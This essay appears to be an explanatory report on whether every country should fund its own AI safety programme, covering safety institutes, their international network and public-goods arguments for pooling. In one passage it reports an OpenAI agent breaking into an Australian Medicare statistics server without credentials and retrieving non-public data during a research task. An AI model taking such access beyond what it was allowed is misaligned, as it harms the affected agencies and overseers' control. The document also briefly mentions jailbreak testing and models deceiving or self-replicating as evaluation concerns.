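# Whether every country should develop its own AI safety policy and investment programme

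## What a national AI safety programme is and which countries have one

A national AI safety programme is a government's policy on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, together with the public money and staff that sustain it. The United Kingdom started the best-known one in April 2023, and ten other countries and the European Union have since set up similar technical bodies. Some people argue that every country should do so, because a government without its own experts must rely on companies or foreign officials to tell it what these systems can do. Others would rather pool the work in a few strong institutions. Sceptics doubt that a country with no leading AI company would achieve much by spending on AI safety, and many people in poorer countries say they first need the money, computing power and skills to do the work on their own terms.

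Part of this disagreement is about words, since people use "AI safety" and "a national programme" for quite different things.

### Basic terms

AI safety here means the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse a system or its makers fail to control it. Researchers used the term this way years before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the first government institutes took their focus from that summit. In the summit's declaration, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), governments identified particular risks at the "frontier" of AI. They defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with narrower systems that could do similar harm. The signatories worried most about cybersecurity and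 biotechnology. Other concerns about AI, such as biased decisions on loans or jobs, mostly fall outside this meaning. Araujo and colleagues think that existing agencies can deal better with AI's effects in their own sectors, while the most advanced models change so fast that they warrant a dedicated body.

A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models, for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model that was at the frontier during the Bletchley summit no longer is, so a government that wants to understand the frontier has to keep funding the study of new models.

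An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. In its early rounds the British institute looked at four matters:

- whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack;
- whether it had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that a person could turn to harm;
- whether it could take a series of actions by itself in ways that humans would struggle to control;
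- whether users could get round its safeguards with "jailbreaks", which are prompts that people write to defeat them.

Ideally, Araujo and colleagues add, a pass or a fail leads to an action that somebody has fixed in advance.

An AI safety institute is a technical government body that runs such tests and studies the risks behind them, usually with no power to regulate. In Seoul in May 2024, governments adopted a looser standard, under which such institutes do safety research, testing "and/or" guidance for AI systems that are already available (quoted in Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). A country could meet that standard with a small office that writes guidance and never tests a frontier model.

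### Four things that go under one name

A national AI safety programme can mean a written policy, binding rules, a technical institute or a research budget. Hardly any government has only one of these, but each has existed somewhere without the others that people tend to assume come with it.

Brazil has a written AI policy but no AI law to back it. The Brazilian Senate's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) is the work plan for a review of that policy. The review covers a strategy, a government plan and Bill 2338 of 2023, which had not become law as of December 2025.

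For almost two years, Germany had an AI law but no technical body of its own for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act, which applies in every member state, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It takes effect in stages and sets binding requirements for certain uses of AI, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), Germany's network regulator, explains. Germany decided to found a safety institute only on 8 June 2026. It acquired the law through EU membership, which is not open to most countries.

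The United Kingdom set up an AI safety institute without binding rules for AI developers. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on governments or companies, and that the country is outside the AI Act. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntarily agreed to let the institute test their models before release. The British approach relied on voluntary commitments from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* described it that way in September 2024, although the Labour Party, which had just come to power, had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most advanced models.

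A country could fund AI safety research without founding an institute, for example by paying university researchers. Canada had a budget before it had a working institute. Its deputy prime minister announced C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024, and that October Araujo and colleagues still knew of no public news from the institute that was to spend it. However, the money was meant for an institute, and Canada now has one. The British government separates the two more clearly. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious science, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI separately from the British institute.

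A policy, a law, a research budget and a testing institute require different resources. A few officials can write a policy. A law needs a parliament and some means of enforcement, though the enforcers may rely on tests that others have run. A research budget can be almost any size, and the researchers it funds can work on models that anyone may download. An institute that tests frontier models before release is the hardest to build, because it needs scarce specialists and the consent of a handful of foreign companies. A national AI safety programme, as defined here, requires a policy and sustained funding and staff. An institute is one way to employ the staff, and binding rules are optional.

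### The institute model

In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues called the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan the "first wave" and found that the three had the same basic structure. The institutes were at most a year old then, and the account is now best read as history.

The British, American and Japanese institutes were all part of government. The British one was in the science and technology department, the American one in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Japanese one in a public agency for information technology. Araujo and colleagues believe that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused could expect stricter rules later, and that it may have given them access to sensitive information from other agencies. The institutes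 were also technical. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models with human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other so that humans can judge their answers. All three institutes dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other parts of government.

None of the three had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues count this as a strength because it kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. But an institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate depends on their goodwill. In April 2024, journalists reported that some developers were not giving the British institute the access it had expected, though the institute denied this.

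The institutes' work covered research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to each. In research, the British institute explored "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, while the American one drafted guidance for developers on managing the risk of misuse. Standards are developed by specialists, who work out good practice and write it down, and then set by an official body, which turns the text into a rule, often an enforceable one. The British institute worked only on developing standards and left setting them to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national centre for data science and AI. Cooperation consisted of the summits, agreements between pairs of institutes and a joint scientific report on the risks.

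The three founding institutes differed widely in ambition. By the autumn of 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on evaluations. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use its partners' tests. A proposal that every country should have an institute therefore needs to specify whether it would develop its own tests or apply those developed by others.

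According to Araujo and colleagues, critics had by then complained that the institutes were too narrow and neglected fairness or national competitiveness, that they repeated the work of existing bodies such as those that write technical standards, and that they were too close to the industry. Critics could say the same of almost any new technical agency. The complaint about industry is the most serious here because it follows directly from the institutes' lack of legal powers.

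### The European exception

The EU instead has an AI Office, which opened in early 2024 and regulates the AI market across the Union. It enforces the AI Act and draws up codes of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. It also has an AI safety unit, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. Araujo and colleagues therefore treat it as a different kind of body that does much of the same work as an institute.

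The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, went further and argued that the AI Office is not a safety institute, because it alone had regulatory powers, its remit was the widest, and the European Commission had only later given it an institute's duties. The think tank also noted that more than 100 days after its launch the AI Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the British body had recruited well-known researchers and published its first progress report after 81 days. This is some evidence about hiring in a large bureaucracy, but little about whether a regulator can evaluate models well once it has the staff. The AI Office can also back its requests with law, which the British institute cannot.

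The dispute over labels reflects a choice about when to regulate. The Centre for Future Generations describes institutes as a way to gather information while nobody yet knows which risks will matter most, so that a government can move quickly to firmer action later. On this view, institutes prepare governments to make rules and do not replace those rules. A government may target the wrong risks if it legislates early, or act too late if it only gathers information.

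### The Network and its ten members

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit in November, when the United States announced its own institute. Japan followed in February 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their efforts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

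Membership differed slightly from the Seoul list. The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not among the ten. Kenya, the only African member, did not sign in Seoul. France takes part both individually and through the EU.

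The press release also announced that, after a meeting in San Diego, the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety". Some members had changed their names too. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

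In July 2026 the same ten members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper records. The members have also run joint testing exercises. The Network remains a forum for work on evaluation methods, and neither the guidance nor the exercises place any obligation on developers.

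### Institutes outside the Network

CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also founded institutes since 2024. The record bears this out clearly for Germany only.

The German decision came from the country's National Security Council. Pralle and colleagues write that a "nucleus" was at work by early August 2026 and that the formal announcement followed on 31 August. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported the launch the same day. For now the institute exists inside two older agencies. According to Invest in Berlin, the capital's site for investors, the Federal Office for Information Security handles cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety more broadly. Together they examine leading models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for the possible loss of control over powerful systems. The government wants the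 institute to stay out of regulation, but the Bundesnetzagentur has a central role in enforcing the AI Act. Interest groups have asked for a clean separation so that developers will cooperate. The institute's final legal form and the scope of its mandate are still undecided.

Brazil has a proposal for an AI safety institute and a budget for a related centre. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, from the international relations think tank CEBRI, outlines an advisory institute that would weigh risks and benefits together. In its national AI plan, the Brazilian government set aside R$40 million for a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. That is less than 0.2% of the plan's total budget, which Udaya News' *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty* (2026) puts at R$23 billion. In August 2026 President Lula announced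 a structure for algorithmic transparency, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026). Algorithmic transparency is worthwhile, but it is different from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

Israel's new institute seems to serve industrial policy. On 16 June 2026 the cabinet approved a national AI programme to make the country what the prime minister called "an AI superpower" (quoted in FDD's *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S*, 2026). The programme includes a National Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to connect government, academia, industry and investors, according to JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*. The Israel Innovation Authority's separate *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) likewise emphasises chips, data centres and supply chains. The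 national plan does call for stronger defences against deepfakes, but the institute would be a safety institute only if it also tested AI systems or studied their risks.

China is harder to judge. It was writing AI safety standards before it had anything that outsiders could confidently call an institute. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues described a Chinese AI Safety Network that linked several research organisations but had little government involvement and no website in Chinese. Their description may be too old to contradict CEPA. They also noted that a Chinese standards committee had published technical guidance on testing the output of generative AI. The committee told companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and the making of biological weapons, but required no specific measures against them.

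CEPA's list leaves out India, which is not a member of the Network either. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, from September 2026, includes India among the countries with comparable institutes. Adding India and Germany to the Network's ten members gives eleven of the 193 UN member states, plus the EU. The other 25 EU countries share in the AI Office.

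Written policies are far more common than institutes, but nobody seems to keep a reliable count of how many of these policies fund safety work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an online repository of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Some of these are international bodies, so the number of countries is smaller. The repository includes the *Observatório Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* and projects as small as a chatbot for procurement staff. Visitors can sort entries by sector, starting year or whether they are binding, but not by whether they fund research on the risks of advanced AI.

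A national AI safety programme can include a written policy, binding rules, a technical institute and a research budget. Almost any government can publish a strategy, and some will do so even if the case for one is weak. Which of the four every country should have, and at what scale, is still an open question. The scale could range from a few officials who read other countries' evaluations to an institute that tests frontier models itself.

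## The view that every country needs its own programme

People who want every country to have its own AI safety programme point out that advanced AI can harm a country even if nobody there builds it. They add that a government needs its own experts to judge what companies tell it, to run tests that foreigners cannot or will not run, and to have influence when other governments write the rules. Advocates usually argue for a single country, as researchers at the think tank Carnegie India have done for India and ministers in Singapore and Australia have done for their own countries. The claim about every country therefore depends on how well their reasons apply to countries with less money and fewer specialists.

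The reasons also support programmes of very different sizes. Some justify only a small expert unit, perhaps a dozen officials who read other countries' evaluations, run occasional tests and advise ministers. Others justify a research programme that invents new tests and safeguards, which takes scientists, computing power and many years of funding. Readers can easily confuse a good argument for a small unit with one for a research programme.

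### Exposure to other countries' models

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

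Australia had not bought this agent or approved its use. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation", so barring its products from the Australian government would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws, and the agency that runs Medicare noticed the email only the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He also said that its direct implications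 were minor, but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

The breach shows clearly that harm can cross borders. It is weaker evidence for a national AI safety institute, because Australia had one, and it neither prevented the breach nor heard about it promptly. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The email came twelve weeks after the breach and four weeks after the company's own staff had written up the incident. A legal duty to report would probably have saved more time than research. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the government now plans a regulator that would enforce safety standards on every frontier company operating in Australia, with financial penalties and a requirement to notify the government of incidents rapidly.

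Supporters of national expertise can reply that somebody still has to understand the notification when it arrives. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that procedures that worked well for malicious attacks were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. People who knew how AI agents behave might have seen its importance sooner, if the Medicare agency had known to call them. That is a reason to have a few such people and to connect them to the officials who handle cyberattacks.

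Japan's recent figures suggest damage on a larger scale, though AI's role is less certain. Japanese companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovery. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives 303 for all of September. The daily rate rose about fivefold between September and early October, from roughly ten reports to more than fifty. The commission's count of people affected since April reached 260 million, about twice Japan's population, because it included many people more than once. The count left out financial and telecommunications firms, so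 the true total may be higher.

Nippon.com's staff write that AI tools probably helped with many of these breaches, but they give no count. They add that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, so there may have been fewer attacks than the 830 reports. Japan's AI safety institute works on the safety of AI systems, not on defending companies' networks, so the surge does not show that it failed. The surge does suggest that a country worried about AI-assisted crime should look first at its ordinary cyber security.

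Some writers in India argue that the country's exposure to AI risks entitles it to make demands of AI companies. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit*, a report from an Indian security think tank, warns that terrorists could use AI models to make chemical or biological weapons. It adds that India "can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from AI leaders" because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. The companies may not comply with such demands.

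The main problem with arguing from exposure is that a country at risk wants the risk reduced but does not necessarily have a reason to do the work itself, since it might prefer to free-ride on others. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the American research organisation RAND offers a partial answer. He argues that AI accidents will keep happening, as they do in other complex technologies, and that countries prepared for them could do better than those that won the initial race to build the best systems. His argument rests on four scenarios rather than a record of past accidents, but it is plausible, and it identifies benefits that go to the country doing the work. For example, no foreign institute can fix Australia's procedures for passing on a warning. Research into making the models themselves safer, however, can help every country wherever it is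 done. Exposure is therefore a strong reason for a small unit and good cyber defences, but only a weak one for a national research programme.

### Expertise inside government

Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) recall in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that before the Bletchley summit in 2023, companies normally briefed government officials on the risks of their own models. An official who could not check the briefing had to take the company's word for it. That official might later have to buy the company's product, write rules for it or sign an international agreement about it.

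Amlan Mohanty and Tejas Bharadwaj, both then at Carnegie India, argued for an Indian institute on these grounds. India was already developing its own tools and frameworks for AI safety, and they thought an institute "could provide the required expertise and institutional backing". They also expected companies to support one, because national testing capacity "could help counteract burdensome regulation". They did not explain why, but presumably a government that can measure a risk has less need for blanket rules against it.

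*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that governments needed "in-house capacity" in research, testing and guidance all at once, because AI was moving so fast and so many questions were open. CSIS adds that public institutes are free of the financial self-interest that made some people doubt the companies' own safety work. Australia's stated aims are more modest. In the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the institute's job is to "monitor, test and share information" on new capabilities and risks so that ministers and regulators can act, while existing agencies remain responsible for harms in their fields. A small unit could do most of that, apart from the testing.

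A ministry that uses AI needs someone who knows enough to recognise what a foreign safety rating doesn't cover. CSIS compares AI safety institutes with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. A sceptic might say that governments routinely judge complicated products they can't make or test, so if a few institutes rated AI models, ministries in other countries could rely on those ratings as car buyers do. But a car is finished when it leaves the factory, whereas a ministry may connect a general-purpose model to its own databases and let it act on what it finds there, which a foreign rating would not cover.

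Finding that person is harder than creating the post. When Australia announced its regulator in November 2026, Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" PM&C recommends that the government explore staff exchanges with frontier companies, arguing that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models can do. Exchanges would bring in knowledge quickly, but the government would be relying on the companies for information about themselves, a dependence that national expertise was supposed to reduce. A weak unit may be worse than none if ministers take its approval as proof that a system is safe.

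Even so, this reason applies to other countries better than the others do. Almost every government will buy AI systems, regulate them or sign agreements about them, and a few competent people would improve all of those decisions. But judging other people's tests takes far fewer resources than inventing new ones, so it is hard to justify a research programme on these grounds.

### Secret information

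Some tests may require information that a state will not give to a foreign body. A tester checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid would want to know the grid's actual weaknesses, and a government would be unwise to share those abroad. Tests on biological and chemical weapons raise a similar problem, because the tester has to know which of a model's answers are dangerous.

Governments' arrangements are consistent with this reasoning but do not prove it. Australia's *National AI Plan* (2025) is "distinct from" the AI work of the country's defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. After the Medicare breach, the government at first withheld its full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Araujo and colleagues suggested that an institute inside government may also have access to sensitive information that a foreign or private tester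 would find hard to get.

The objection is that most of these secrets concern threats that are not specific to one country. A dangerous pathogen is equally dangerous everywhere, so a single well-informed government could test whether a model helps with biological weapons and warn the rest. Few countries have the relevant specialists, and allies already share intelligence. However, a government that tests with secret information may keep the results secret too, so other countries would learn only what it chose to tell them. An ally also cannot easily test a country's power grid, tax records or military networks without access to them.

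This argument supports only a fairly limited conclusion. Most states have some systems that they would not open to foreigners, so most would benefit from having a few people with security clearance who can test how AI models might attack those systems. These testers could work in an existing cyber security agency. The argument does not justify a separate institute, and a research programme would be of little help unless the country already had the secret knowledge to put into it.

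### Laws, languages and public services

An AI system that works well in one country may break the law in another or misunderstand its people. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published by Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, describes the rules for health care there as a "complex network" of national and state laws covering privacy, consumer rights, medical products and the conduct of health workers. A British or American institute has no particular reason to check a model against the law of an Australian state.

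But Australian regulators already do that kind of checking. Health regulators know health law, and the review expected the department's legislation to need only minor changes to deal with AI. Differences in law are a reason to give existing regulators some technical help. They have little to do with whether a frontier model can escape its makers' control, which does not depend on the country where it is used.

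Language is a better example, since safeguards that hold in English may fail in another language. *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* (Teo, 2025) counts more than 1,200 languages and dialects in Southeast Asia. Developers in California are unlikely to test for most of them unless somebody asks. Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, is one of the most active advocates of AI safety work by small states. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, she described her region as very interested in using AI but only now becoming "much more aware of the extent of the risks".

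Singapore has responded by working with its neighbours. Regional partners contributed data to SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia, and developers in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam have since used it. In November 2024, Singapore's media regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence also ran an exercise in which more than 50 people from nine countries tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes. They compared the models' behaviour in English and in other languages. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* quotes the ministry as saying that "no one party can accomplish that alone". This supports the claim that each country has something to contribute, but counts against the claim that each needs to do the work separately. Cultural stereotypes also differ from the severe risks that most safety institutes study, though the same method could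 be used for both.

CSIS also objects that if ten jurisdictions each demand proof of safety by their own measure, companies face costs that are "often prohibitively" high, and trade suffers. It proposes that governments agree on common measures and then each choose how strict to be, as they do with cars and aircraft. A country could accept this and still write test questions in its own languages. That would take linguists and subject experts, perhaps for a few weeks a year, and someone in government who can organise them.

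### Dependence on foreign institutes

A country that relies on British or American evaluations has no control over what those institutes test, what they publish or whether they continue. CSIS unintentionally provides some evidence for this worry. When it described the American institute in autumn 2024, Congress had not yet passed a law to establish it, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that had written to ask for one. The institute has since dropped "safety" from its name.

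CSIS also advised the United States to use the Network to advocate for American interests, because the practices members agreed on would "predominantly affect U.S. companies". That is a normal aim for a government, but it gives a ministry elsewhere some reason to want a second opinion on an American evaluation of an American model. CSIS itself hoped the Network would save its members from repeating each other's research, and was not arguing for independent programmes abroad.

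Waiting for other countries also delays action. In 2024 Teo called international talks slow and said that Singapore had to "move when we are able to", according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. She hoped Singapore's work in the meantime would be a useful reference for others.

A national institute would still depend on foreigners, because it needs the consent of a handful of companies, most of them American, to test the leading models before release. If the US government told those companies to stop working with foreign testers, a new institute in Nairobi or Jakarta would lose its access at the same time as the British one. But it would keep its staff and methods, and could go on studying the models that anyone can download. That work would have some value, since the best of those models are only some months behind the leading ones.

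Unlike the arguments about expertise and exposure, this one is a reason to do research. If other countries' evaluations stop, officials who only read them will have nothing to read, and a country that wants a replacement will have to be able to design and run the tests itself. However, a few strong institutes under different governments would protect everyone else against a change of course in Washington or London, and each further institute would add less protection than the one before. The argument therefore supports a second, third or fourth research programme much more strongly than it supports one in every country.

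### A seat in negotiations

The last reason is diplomatic. Mohanty and Bharadwaj wrote in June 2024 that an institute "would ensure India's continued involvement in these conversations", including at the next summit in France. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, published that September, their colleague Rudra Chaudhuri (2024) offered "loose thoughts" on the form an Indian institute might take, after discussions with people in industry and government.

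Countries have taken part in international AI safety work without having an institute, despite the claim that they need one. India had none when it signed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Kenya, France and Australia were all founding members of the Network before they had institutes, according to CSIS's account of the membership. India now has a comparable body but is still not a member of the Network. Governments seem to have chosen their partners at least partly for other reasons, such as regional balance or existing alliances.

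A better version of the argument is that a country that has joined international discussions gains influence by contributing something to them. Singapore is the obvious example. With 6 million people, it designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute instead of founding a new agency. It has also worked with Rwanda on an AI playbook for small states. In May 2026 it hosted an international conference on the science of AI safety. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) called hosting it a privilege that her country did not "take lightly". She described Singapore's aim modestly in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Fireside Chat at Fortune Brainstorm AI*, saying that it hoped to "contribute to this conversation" while the world still lacked common standards.

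In *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo told a United Nations panel that trust in AI had to rest on evidence, which "certainly requires sustained investment in research". She said that Singapore had set aside $1 billion for a national AI research plan, and that "we have to put money behind this effort". Responsible AI is only one part of the research this sum covers, so it is not a measure of spending on safety, but it does show that one small state wants to produce research as well as read it.

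It is hard to say how much of Singapore's influence comes from that research. The country is rich, its universities are strong, and it has convened the Forum of Small States at the United Nations for more than thirty years. A poorer country that copied the institute would not gain these other advantages. The argument also weakens as more countries act on it, since an institute attracts attention partly because most governments do not have one. If every government had one, a small country would need to offer something the others lacked, such as tests in languages nobody else covers.

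## The view that safety work should be pooled

If researchers in one country found a reliable way to stop AI models from deceiving people, every other country could use it equally well. Advocates of pooling think it would be wasteful for nearly 200 governments to look for the same method separately, and would rather have countries share the cost of a few strong institutions. This makes good sense for some safety work and little sense for the rest, and economists had worked out how to distinguish the two decades before the first AI safety institute opened.

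### Public goods and free-riding

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far AI safety resembles a stable climate. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if people can be kept from using it. In the paper's examples, an oil reserve is both, while fish in the open sea are rival but hard to keep boats away from. A satellite network is excludable but not rival, because its owner can shut out people who don't pay but can add a customer without serving the rest any worse. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good, and it is a global one because it benefits people everywhere.

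People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A government can prevent this free-riding by taxing everyone, as it does to fund an army, but nobody can tax countries. The economist Scott Barrett explains in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that agreements between states therefore have to be "self-enforcing". Each state must find it worthwhile to keep its promises without a world government to compel it.

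Some groups provide a public good anyway. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost. In an "intermediate" group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, and it may or may not provide the good. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices a missing contribution, and its members contribute only if they are forced to or offered a separate reward.

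Olson thought that a group was more likely to provide a good if its members had very unequal interests in it, and countries' stakes in AI are extremely unequal. The 193 members of the United Nations may therefore be a privileged group rather than a latent one. The British government acted as a member of a privileged group would when it committed its first £100 million seven months before the United States announced an institute. But a country paying alone buys the amount that suits itself, which is usually less than would suit everyone. Blomquist and colleagues add that a great power might supply safety standards that mainly serve its own interests and protect its technological lead. Olson also saw that a privileged group could fail if each member waited for another to pay, though he doubted that they would all keep making that mistake.

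AI safety is only partly a public good. Once researchers publish a safety method, anyone can use it, but the specialists, money and computing power that one country uses to develop it are unavailable to others. A government can also keep its test results secret or share them only with allies. Companies tend to spend too little on safety because they bear the full cost and much of the benefit goes to other people.

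Blomquist and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of pooling the work, and they identify three difficulties with treating AI safety as a global public good. One is that responsibility may become too diffuse. If everyone is responsible for safety, the few companies and governments that could prevent a disaster can more easily avoid blame for not doing so. Contributions from a hundred countries would not make up for a developer that released a dangerous model.

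Another difficulty is that safety research can make AI more capable. A better understanding of how a model works may help people both supervise it and build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues think that governments can share monitoring tools, testing procedures and incident response plans fairly safely. They find it much harder to separate research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, from research that makes the systems more capable. This is a problem for advocates of pooling, because new alignment methods are among the things most worth funding jointly, but rival governments would be especially reluctant to share the research behind them.

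The remaining difficulty is that poorer countries may see safety requirements as unfairly slowing their development. Climate negotiators faced the same complaint and responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but rich ones have more.

### How contributions combine

Whether every country should contribute to a public good depends on how the contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining them. Suppose countries contribute x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and everybody then enjoys the amount X.

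- **Sum:** X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases work this way, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.
- **Best shot:** X is the largest single contribution. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both main polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.
- **Weakest link:** X is the smallest single contribution. The last naturally occurring case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. As Barrett notes in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the disease would still exist if health workers there had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts.

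Hirshleifer found that countries underprovide weakest-link goods less, and best-shot goods more, than goods that depend on the sum of contributions. A country that cuts its contribution to a weakest-link good reduces how much of the good it gets itself, so it can't free-ride on the others. With a best-shot good, everyone except the largest contributor can stop contributing and lose nothing, and the largest contributor considers only its own gain. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules on volunteers in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989). The volunteers behaved much as the theory predicted when they chose in turn, but got only part of the way to the best outcome when they chose at the same time. Governments can talk to each other first and have far more at stake, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how they would behave.

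Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods. If astronomers found that an asteroid was going to hit the Earth, he argues, a single country would have enough reason to pay to deflect it. He and Hirshleifer are both right, because the outcome depends on how the benefit to each country compares with the cost. Suppose that a new safety method would cost $10 billion to develop. If it would be worth $12 billion to the United States, the American government has a reason to pay for it, and everyone else gets it free. If it would be worth $6 billion to the United States and $3 billion each to Britain and Japan, none of the three has a reason to pay alone, although together they would gain $2 billion. Barrett gives two real examples of projects in which countries had to combine: CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion project.

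The main tasks in AI safety fall under different rules:

| Task | How contributions combine | Who needs to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a new alignment method | Mostly by the best effort | A few strong teams, with other countries sharing the cost |
| Guarding dangerous models against theft | By the weakest effort | Every country that hosts copies of them |
| Defending power grids, hospitals and government networks | By the weakest effort, though most of the harm is local | Every country |
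| General tests of a frontier model | By the sum, with diminishing returns | Several independent testers |
| Tests in particular languages | By the sum, with little overlap | Countries where people speak them |

A new alignment method is close to a pure best-shot good, because the world needs only one that works. But nobody knows in advance which team will find it, so a few teams with different ideas are better than one. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls such in-between cases "better-shot", because the best effort counts most but the others still add something. On this basis, a country with few specialists would do better to help fund a good team abroad than to start a weak one at home. Advocates of pooling want binding contributions because the country could also be tempted to use the results without paying.

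Security follows the weakest-link rule. Thieves who want a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, will go for the worst-guarded copy. This risk concerns only the countries that host such copies, and for now most don't. Ordinary cyber security is different because every country has networks to defend. A badly defended power grid mainly endangers the people who depend on it, although criminals can also use hijacked computers in one country to attack another. Every country therefore has something to do under the weakest-link rule, but the work is mostly competent cyber security and law enforcement, with little research.

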